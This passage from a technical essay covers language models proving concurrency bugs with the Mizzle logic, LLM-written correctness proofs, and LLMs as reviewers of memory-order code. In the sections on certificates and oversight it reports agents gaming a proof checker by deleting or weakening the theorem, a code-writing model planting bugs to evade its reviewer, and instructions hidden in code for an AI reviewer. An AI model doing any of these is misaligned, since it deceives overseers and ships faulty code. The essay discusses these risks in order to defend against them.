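A Mizzle proof follows one such execution, recording at each point what code each thread has left to run and what the relevant memory locations contain. At each step, the language model picks a thread and applies the rule for its next operation, and Rocq checks that the step is legal. For instance, the rule for a successful compare-and-swap applies only if the location holds the expected value. Because a rule involves only the thread that moves and the memory it touches, the proof can also use a summary of a library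 function instead of stepping through its code.

The proof ends when it reaches a fault, which can be of three kinds:

- **Stuckness:** a thread cannot take another step, for example after a failed assertion or an out-of-bounds access.
- **A memory race:** two threads are both about to access the same location, at least one of them to write and at least one non-atomically.
- **Non-linearizability:** a data structure's calls return results that no one-at-a-time order could explain.

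For the third kind, as with RELINCHE, somebody has to supply a simple reference version of the data structure, but the language model doesn't have to write a harness. Moine and colleagues define a single client that can start any number of threads, each making one call, which covers every valid use. For the buggy stack, it is enough to show an execution in which both pushes return, then one pop returns 2 and the next finds the stack empty. Rocq can confirm by computation that no ordering of the four calls could produce these results.

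Moine and colleagues proved two theorems about the logic, and Rocq checked both. Write init(*e*) for the starting state of program *e*, and →* for any number of steps. Soundness means that if Mizzle has a proof that *e* reaches a fault, there is a faulty state *c* with

init(*e*) →* *c*

Completeness means the converse, that if such a state exists, so does a Mizzle proof. It requires that the program contain no hard-coded memory addresses, which ordinary OCaml programs don't. Without completeness, a maintainer who demanded a proof with every report might reject real bugs that the logic could not express. Even when a proof exists, though, a language model may fail to find it.

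Both theorems assume sequential consistency. Certified bugs are still real under OCaml's weak memory model, because it permits every sequentially consistent execution. However, Mizzle can't certify a bug that depends on reordering, such as the missing release in push. That bug doesn't meet Mizzle's definition of a race either. The writer fills in the node before publishing its address, and under sequential consistency the other thread gets the address only afterwards, so the two threads are never about to access the node at the same moment. Moine and colleagues leave weak memory to future work.

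### Certificates written by Claude Opus 5.5

Moine and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could write these proofs, giving it a guide to the logic, a worked example and access to Rocq. They used 34 racy programs translated from DataRaceBench and 23 versions of standard concurrent data structures with bugs inserted by hand.

| | Races | Linearizability bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 34 | 23 |
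| Lines of OCaml | 4–44 | 24–62 |
| Lines of proof | 23–129 | 81–156 |
| Average cost per program | $0.43 | $0.71 |
| Highest cost per program | $1.00 | $1.10 |

Claude tried each program three times and produced a valid proof in all 171 runs, usually in one to four minutes. The result also held for 30 programs that Moine and colleagues added after finishing the guide, including some with locks, which the guide did not cover.

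The experiment shows how little effort it takes to prove that a bug exists, not how well Claude reviews code. Claude knew that every program was faulty, though not where, and it may have seen the DataRaceBench programs in training. The inserted bugs were also fairly simple. Moine and colleagues say they do not claim to make language models better at finding bugs.

They also had an agent look for unknown bugs in Saturn, an OCaml library of lock-free data structures. It found two and certified both. The first is in a queue with a size limit, where an insertion links its node and then updates the tail pointer. A call to `is_full` between those steps uses the old pointer and can report that a full queue has room. The second affects the `length` function of the hash table and the skip list, which share a counter. A thread that helps another finish an insertion may fail to report that insertion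 to a `length` call in progress. The call can then count a later removal but not the insertion, and return the wrong size. A script written to trigger this bug succeeded only about once in 20,000 runs, so a maintainer who tried a few hundred runs might have dismissed the report as a false alarm.

A certificate can also reveal a bug that the current settings hide. ThreadSanitizer, run 100 times on each of the 34 racy programs, reported races in 31. In one of the three it missed, two iterations of a parallel loop write to the same location, but the loop library's default settings put both iterations in one batch, so they run one after the other. Mizzle's proof assumes a specification under which all iterations may run at once. This is reasonable, since a program shouldn't depend on the batch size, but the maintainer has to trust that specification, as well as Rocq, the formal description of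 OCaml, and the tool that translates OCaml programs into it.

### Correct verdicts without a valid witness

Other language models have done much worse at backing up their verdicts. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP, about a third of which can run forever. For each program that can run forever, the model had to supply a witness, which is a graph of program states with a cycle that the execution can repeat forever. UAutomizer, an existing verifier, then checked whether the program could follow the graph.

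GPT-5 achieved an F1 of 0.97 on the non-terminating programs, but UAutomizer accepted its witnesses for only 41.4 per cent of the non-terminating programs it identified. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was similar, at 40.7 per cent. GPT-5's witness graphs were all in the right format, so the failures came from their content. If a maintainer ignored every alarm without a valid witness, GPT-5's detection rate would fall from about 98 per cent to 41 per cent.

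GPT-5 did not necessarily guess the remaining verdicts. Sultan and colleagues used one validator, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it. The graph format is also awkward. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a correct graph 80 per cent of the time, but was right 87 per cent of the time when it only had to state which inputs make the program run forever. The 80 per cent is about twice its rate on the whole set, which suggests that longer programs cause much of the difficulty.

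Claude Opus 5.5 had several advantages in the Mizzle experiment over the language models in the termination study. It was newer, the programs were short, and it could try a step, read Rocq's error message and correct itself. On the linearizability bugs, it called Rocq about ten times per program, and an average of 1.6 of those calls failed. The models in the termination study had to write the whole witness without feedback from the validator. Feedback probably accounts for part of the difference in results, but neither study tested its effect separately.

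Even the verdicts were less reliable for concurrent programs. GPT-5 failed on 15 per cent of the programs in the main multi-threaded category, mostly by raising false alarms, but on almost none of the programs that tested ordinary loops, arrays or recursion.

### Separation logic and weak memory

A proof of correctness has to cover every execution. Separation logic keeps this manageable by tracking which thread owns which memory. The assertion `data ↦ 1` means that `data` holds 1 and that the thread with this assertion may access it. Since no other thread can have the same assertion, a proof about this thread can ignore the others when reasoning about `data`.

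In message passing, ownership has to move from the writer to the reader. Write {P} code {Q} for the claim that if P holds before the code runs, Q holds afterwards. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the rules for the flag are:

```text
{ data ↦ 1 }   flag.store(1, release)     { }
{ }            r = flag.load(acquire)     { if r = 1, then data ↦ 1 }
```

The writer gives up ownership of `data` at the release write. A reader that sees the flag set receives `data ↦ 1`, so it can only read 1. No such rule exists for a relaxed write without a barrier, so a proof of the faulty version fails at the line with the bug. A proof of the faulty push fails in the same way, because a relaxed compare-and-swap cannot transfer ownership of the node's fields.

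Su and Colvin list several logics of this kind. RSL, GPS and FSL cover parts of the C memory model. iGPS and iRC11 adapt Iris to weak memory, and Cosmo does the same for OCaml. Researchers have used these logics to verify the Michael–Scott queue, several locks and part of Rust's library. Other researchers used a different method to verify a lock-free double-ended queue for Arm. Proofs about real lock-free code under weak memory are therefore possible, but they have required experts, and most of the available methods prove only safety, not that a thread ever finishes.

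### Correctness proofs written by language models

Language models have recently become very good at writing machine-checked proofs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new ones, with up to 30 retries for each. Claude proved every lemma, 79 per cent at the first attempt. The hardest lemma took 4.7 hours. Claude also proved all 217 lemmas taken from RustBelt, a project that verifies Rust library types such as `Arc` and `Mutex`.

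Claude could have memorised the original proofs, since they are public. Kan and colleagues report that its proofs differed from the originals except where a lemma was trivial. They also tested Claude on 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, although versions existed in Rocq, and it proved all of these too.

In every case, though, people had already chosen the definitions and broken the problem into lemmas. Someone who has just written a new lock-free queue has no such list of lemmas. The original RustBelt also assumes sequential consistency. A later version uses iRC11 to cover weak memory, but Kan and colleagues did not test Claude on it.

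Results were lower on Verus, which adds specifications and proofs to Rust. Verus relies on an automatic solver, so its trusted part is larger than Rocq's. In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the proofs from verified concurrent programs and asked coding agents to restore them within 20 minutes. In one task, a thread has read an atomic flag showing that a cell is initialised, and the missing proof code has to obtain permission to read the cell, the same transfer of ownership as in message passing. However, none of the tasks involves weak-memory reasoning, which the researchers leave to future work.

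Four agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna, repaired 56 to 64 of the 75 single gaps (75 to 85 per cent). When they had to restore all the missing proofs in a module at once, they completed only 5 to 8 of 17 modules. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that coordinating several repairs is harder than making one, but the number of gaps per module accounts for much of the drop. Most modules have two to eight gaps, and an agent that repaired each one independently at its single-gap rate would complete about six to nine modules.

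All seven of the single gaps that defeated every agent involved atomic operations. These are also the operations that matter most in lock-free code.

The most ambitious proof covers a weak memory model. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system kernel from MIT, and a few of its programs. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines, written largely by Claude Code. The project took 102 days and found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal description of RISC-V processors that the proof depends on. The proof is about the compiled binary, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct.

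Their memory model is TSO with one relaxation, which lets a core's reads take effect out of order. It represents memory as a log of writes. Each core has a minimum position in the log, and each read returns the latest value as of some position at or after that minimum. Suppose that, in message passing, the writer has put `data = 1` at position 1 and `flag = 1` at position 2, and the reader's minimum is still 0. The reader can read `flag` as of position 2 and get 1, then read `data` as of position 0 and get the old value. A barrier between the two reads raises the minimum to 2, so the second read must return 1. The writer needs no barrier, because its writes enter the log in program order.

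Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof, helped the language models design its intermediate layers and specifications, and wrote prompts that totaled about three times the length of their paper. xv6 relies mostly on locks, with lock-free flags in a few places. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well language models prove lock-free data structures correct under the C++ or Arm memory model.

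### What a certificate leaves open

A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes its theorem, but not whether that theorem is the one the user needed. Kan and colleagues warn that an agent with permission to edit the file can satisfy the checker by deleting the statement it was meant to prove or replacing it with a weaker one. Their system therefore checks that every target lemma is still present and unchanged, and blocks attempts to assume the result as an axiom.

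A theorem can be too weak even if nobody has tampered with it. The xv6 theorem restricts what the system may print after a user types a command, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it. They had to run xv6 to see that it produces output.

The memory model is also part of the theorem. The faulty push publishes complete nodes under the model used for xv6, as under TSO, so Rocq would rightly accept a proof that it does. But RISC-V, like Arm, allows writes to different locations to be reordered. A maintainer who read only "verified for RISC-V" would not know that the proof doesn't cover chips that reorder them.

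Bug certificates depend on the specification in the same way. Mizzle's proof shows that Saturn's `length` function is not linearizable. If the specification required only an approximate length, the proof would still be valid, but there would be no bug to fix.

If the language model finds no bug certificate, the maintainer learns little. Mizzle's completeness theorem means that every bug of the three kinds that can occur under sequential consistency has a proof, but the language model may have failed to find it. A bug that occurs only under weak memory may have no Mizzle proof.

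A failed attempt to prove correctness is weak evidence of a bug. The seven gaps that none of the four agents in VerusWeave could fill came from programs that people had already verified, so a proof existed for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later found five of those proofs. The logic may also be too weak for the code. For example, a relaxed compare-and-swap in the stack's pop could not be proved safe in a logic with no counterpart to C++'s rule for release sequences. If a language model finds neither a proof nor a bug certificate, it should report "unknown", and the patch still needs another kind of review.

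## What this implies for using language models as overseers

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems when people can't fully check the work because there is too much of it or it is too hard. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a standard definition for each difficulty. Amodei and colleagues (2016) define it as making good use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) define it as supervising systems that may outperform people at the skills a task needs. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz applies the idea to code, saying that people's ability to verify it has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

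Lock-free code presents both difficulties, since few engineers can judge it and language models can write it quickly. The obvious remedy is to have language models do the reviewing too. The evidence on memory orders suggests a more limited arrangement, by an argument with five premises:

1. AI-written code is outgrowing expert review, so something else has to do part of the reviewing.
2. A language model can replace an expert only if it rarely misses a bug and its misses differ from the author's.
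3. Nobody has shown that unaided language models meet this standard for memory orders.
4. A model checker's verdict does not depend on the language model's judgement.
5. The choice of what to check still does.

If all five hold, language models can do much of the work, but somebody has to test or approve what they ask the checker.

### How fast AI-written code is growing

The most detailed figures come from one company. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a business software firm that had set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold. Automated review filled much of the gap:

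| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. He et al. warn that such measures miss defects, and these measures would certainly miss a memory-order fault that first causes problems two years later on a different processor.

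AI agents opened over 40 per cent of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Google said in April that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, up from 50 per cent the previous fall, although engineers still approve it (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*).

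None of these figures separates out low-level code. The firm that He and colleagues studied writes Ruby, TypeScript, Python and Go. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and that smaller increase could be due to chance. Kernels and databases are mostly old code, so AI may have raised the output of their developers less. The first premise is therefore well supported for ordinary software but only plausible for code with hand-picked memory orders.

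### Why a reviewer's misses have to differ from the author's

Suppose two reviewers each miss 100 of 1,000 bugs. If their errors are independent, the second catches 90 of the 100 that the first missed, and 10 bugs get past both. If they share half their misses, 50 bugs get past both.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the reviewers' miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of bugs that both miss is

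*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With two miss rates of 10 per cent, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*:

| Correlation between errors | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.44 (half the misses shared) | 5% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

The same arithmetic applies to an author and a reviewer. Suppose a body of code has 1,000 places where someone could choose the wrong memory order. The author gets 100 of them wrong, and the reviewer would also misjudge 100. If they share half their errors, the reviewer passes 50 of the author's 100 bugs, despite judging 90 per cent of the places correctly.

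Several recent studies have measured how much language models' errors overlap, though none tested the models on memory orders. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models to judge factual claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their text answers. They also trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between these verdicts from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind of classifier, that share rose slightly. A maintainer who picks a reviewer from another company therefore gets less protection than they might expect. Better models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models make more similar errors.

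Code shows the same pattern. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their errors were independent. Many programs had to find the smallest circle around three points but instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in three programming languages.

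Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 mostly small or older language models on 224 problems. Voting gave 43 or 44 per cent of the benefit it would have given if errors were independent, and less than 30 per cent when one model wrote all the versions. Errors overlapped more on edge cases than on ordinary inputs, which is a bad sign for memory ordering, where the failing execution is nearly always unusual.

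Adding more reviewers does not solve the problem, because language models tend to fail on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole panel fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 language models. Based on the pairwise correlations, all 67 should have failed together on 2.3 per cent of the problems, but they did so on 5.2 per cent (17 of 330).

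These studies compare answers or programs, and spotting an error may be easier than avoiding it. In *Broken by Default* (2026), language models reviewed 89 provably vulnerable programs they had written and recognised 70 (79 per cent) as vulnerable. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), a study of updating old Python code, language models caught on average about 68 per cent of the changes in behaviour they had introduced, though one caught all its own errors and another approved every one.

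A different reviewer is not automatically a better one. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 correct each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running them:

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

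GPT-5.5's solutions improved more when Claude reviewed them than when GPT-5.5 reviewed them itself. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it broke more correct ones than it repaired faulty ones, so the reviewer's skill mattered at least as much as its independence from the model that wrote the solution.

### What a checker settles

Nobody has published even the rate at which today's language models miss memory-order errors. The litmus-test studies cover no model newer than GPT-5, and the data-race benchmarks leave out most ordering questions. So the third premise is a claim about missing evidence, and one good benchmark result could overturn it.

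A model checker such as GenMC avoids shared errors on the question it is given, because it explores the same executions whether or not the language model classifies the code as safe. To keep this advantage, the project's own test system should run the checker and publish the output, so that nobody has to rely on the language model's account of the result.

A language model can repeat an error from its code in the test harness it writes. If it assumes no thread pops during a push, it may leave out the release ordering and then write a harness that never tests a pop during a push. Similarly, an agent that computes the wrong circle could also write an assertion that requires it.

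A maintainer can test a harness with planted faults, and the result applies to every later run of that harness, but a written verdict on one patch can't be tested this way.

The argument so far assumes that bugs are accidental. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in a post with the same title as the talk, also consider AI-written code that introduces bugs intentionally, and they watch for signs that the code-writing model is learning to get around its reviewer. A missing release would suit a saboteur because tests on x86 hardware can't expose it. A model that can read the harness could also put the bug where the harness doesn't cover it. The language model that writes the code should therefore neither write nor see the harness.

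### Human experts miss these bugs too

It would be unfair to hold language models to a standard that people don't meet. On the blog Eyes Above The Waves (2018), a programmer describes a crash that seemed to involve Crossbeam's lock-free queue. The programmer saw no obvious memory-order bug in the code, then found in the project's history that newer versions had fixed a couple of such bugs. Vithanage and Liljedahl, who diagnosed the ring-buffer fault in DPDK, note that programmers sometimes treat barriers as a cure-all for ordering problems.

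People and language models also make many of the same mistakes. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 changes to open-source projects that each introduced a defect, which developers fixed after a median of 88 days. Eleven language models given the original tasks completed 61 per cent of them on average, but only 15 per cent without the defect, so roughly three quarters of their working solutions had the same defect as the human author's. Because the study only included changes where the human author had introduced a defect, it doesn't show that language models write worse code than people. It does show that replacing a human author with a language model, or the reverse, gives less independence than one might hope.

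The objection succeeds against anyone who demands perfection from a language model, but it does not show that a model can replace an expert, because nobody seems to have tested both on the same weak-memory bugs. A popular model could also repeat the same misunderstanding in thousands of projects, whereas a maintainer's misunderstanding affects only the code they review.

### Newer language models may already be good enough

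The best evidence for this comes from hardware design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models on 114 pairs of small circuit descriptions in the Verilog language, one correct and one faulty. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5 per cent of the bugs, but most rejected between 2 and 59 per cent of the correct circuits. Claude Haiku 5.5 did well on both measures, missing 3.5 per cent of the bugs and rejecting 1.8 per cent of the correct circuits. But if only 2 per cent of changes had a bug, about half the changes it rejected would be correct.

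Circuit descriptions resemble concurrent code in that many things happen at once, so similar results for memory orders are plausible. On 42 designs, the language models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (each bug counted once per language model) but only 9 of 504 that a program had planted by changing a single operator. The easiest memory-order benchmark to build would replace a release order with a relaxed one. That also changes only one word, so the benchmark could make reviewers look better than they are. Mahmud also asked three of the language models for five answers on each circuit. All five agreed on 93 to 94 per cent of the circuits, so a majority vote could not correct most of the errors.

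If a current language model caught nearly all of a few hundred real ordering bugs with few false alarms, the case for requiring a checker on every change would be much weaker. A checker would still be worth running on code where a single missed bug can corrupt data.

### Most code can avoid hand-tuned memory orders

*Atomics Cut Content*, a programmer's essay, points out that memory models seldom matter to people who don't write lock-free code. A project can require locks, or C++'s default sequentially consistent atomics, everywhere except in a few named files. A text search can enforce this rule without any judgement by rejecting other memory orders outside those files. Leaving out the memory orders in the faulty Treiber stack push would have prevented the bug, because the default includes release semantics.

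This is the strongest objection to the argument because it undermines the first premise for this kind of code. If the exceptions come to a few thousand lines that rarely change, experts can keep up with them no matter how much other code AI produces. Google's migration to Arm suggests that such edits are rare.

Avoiding hand-written weakly ordered code has limits. Somebody still has to write the locks, and both the Linux spinlock and the lock that Huawei ported to Arm needed careful memory ordering. Some projects will also not accept slower code. The DPDK engineers could have made every access to their counters sequentially consistent, but they chose a faster repair. Sequentially consistent atomics also don't prevent the ABA problem or stop memory from being freed too early. A verified library protects against more bugs, but only for the properties and memory model in its proof.

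People can also expect too much of the default order. In the PostgreSQL discussion *pg_atomic_compare_exchange_\*() and memory barriers*, a developer traces a bug to a compare-and-swap that was supposed to act as a full barrier. On an older Arm chip, it did so only when it succeeded, because a failed attempt executed just the acquire read, which is a one-way barrier.

For most teams, the sensible first step is still to forbid hand-tuned memory orders wherever speed doesn't require them. That leaves hand-tuned code to review in kernels, databases, language runtimes and the concurrency libraries that other programs depend on.

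### Who should do what

For that remaining code, a language model can serve as a first filter, write harnesses, or approve changes. The consequences of its mistakes matter most.

| Role | After a mistake | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, with people still reviewing everything | A person may still catch the bug | Real bugs found per hour spent on alarms |
| Filter that decides what people see | Nobody else looks | Miss rate on real ordering bugs |
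| Harness writer | The checker passes faulty code | Share of known bugs that its harnesses expose |
| Approver | The bug ships | Miss rate, overlap with the author's errors, resistance to manipulation |

Sashiko works as a filter in the first sense, and its results on past kernel bugs justify that use, although nobody knows how many of the bugs it caught involve memory ordering. Using a language model to decide which changes people need not review requires much stronger evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of ordering bugs, the model would have to catch about 300 real ones without a miss.

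A safer filter would send every change that touches an atomic operation or a barrier to the checker, and a text search is again enough to find these changes. The language model would then look for changes that break the ordering without touching an atomic operation. For example, someone might add a field to the stack's nodes and fill it in after the compare-and-swap has published the node.

A filter should also raise more alarms when they go to a checker than when they go to people. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall to avoid false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy reviewer. Their rule is to report a suspected bug only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected burden of checking it and of being wrong. Suppose, for illustration, catching a bug saves 40 hours and investigating an alarm takes a person four. Counting only these hours, an alarm is worth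 raising if it has at least a 10 per cent chance of being right. If a checker with a ready harness cuts the person's share to 12 minutes, the threshold drops to 0.5 per cent.

Writing harnesses is the most promising of the three roles, because people can test a harness before they rely on it. The decisive experiment would use perhaps 100 ordering bugs already fixed in projects such as Linux, MongoDB and Crossbeam. A language model would write a harness for each bug without seeing the fix. A harness would succeed if the checker reported the bug in the old code and nothing in the repaired code. The experiment would also show how often the code is too large or too entangled for a checker, which may be the main obstacle.

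Approval is the hardest role to justify. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can supersede human inspection, and proposes that several independent agents must all agree before a change is merged. It acknowledges that a language model may silently approve code it doesn't understand, that author and reviewer may have the same blind spots, and that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer in the code. Requiring agreement reduces misses only to the extent that the agents make different errors, and it lets a false alarm from any one agent block a sound change. If three agents each reject 10 per cent of sound changes independently, about 27 per cent will be blocked.

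Before a language model could approve memory-order changes by itself, it would need a low miss rate on bugs written by language models as well as by humans, since the two rates can differ. When Trębacz and colleagues cut their reviewer's thinking budget, its recall dropped faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The model would also need to withstand deliberate attempts to deceive it, and someone would have to retest it whenever the model or prompt changed. No published evidence comes close to showing that a language model meets these requirements for lock-free code.

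A workable alternative is to approve changes that pass the checker. An expert approves the harness, the assertions and the choice of memory model once, and the language model can then revise the code any number of times, provided it cannot edit any of the three. The expert must review them again when the code's interface or intended behaviour changes, or when the project adds a processor with a weaker memory model.
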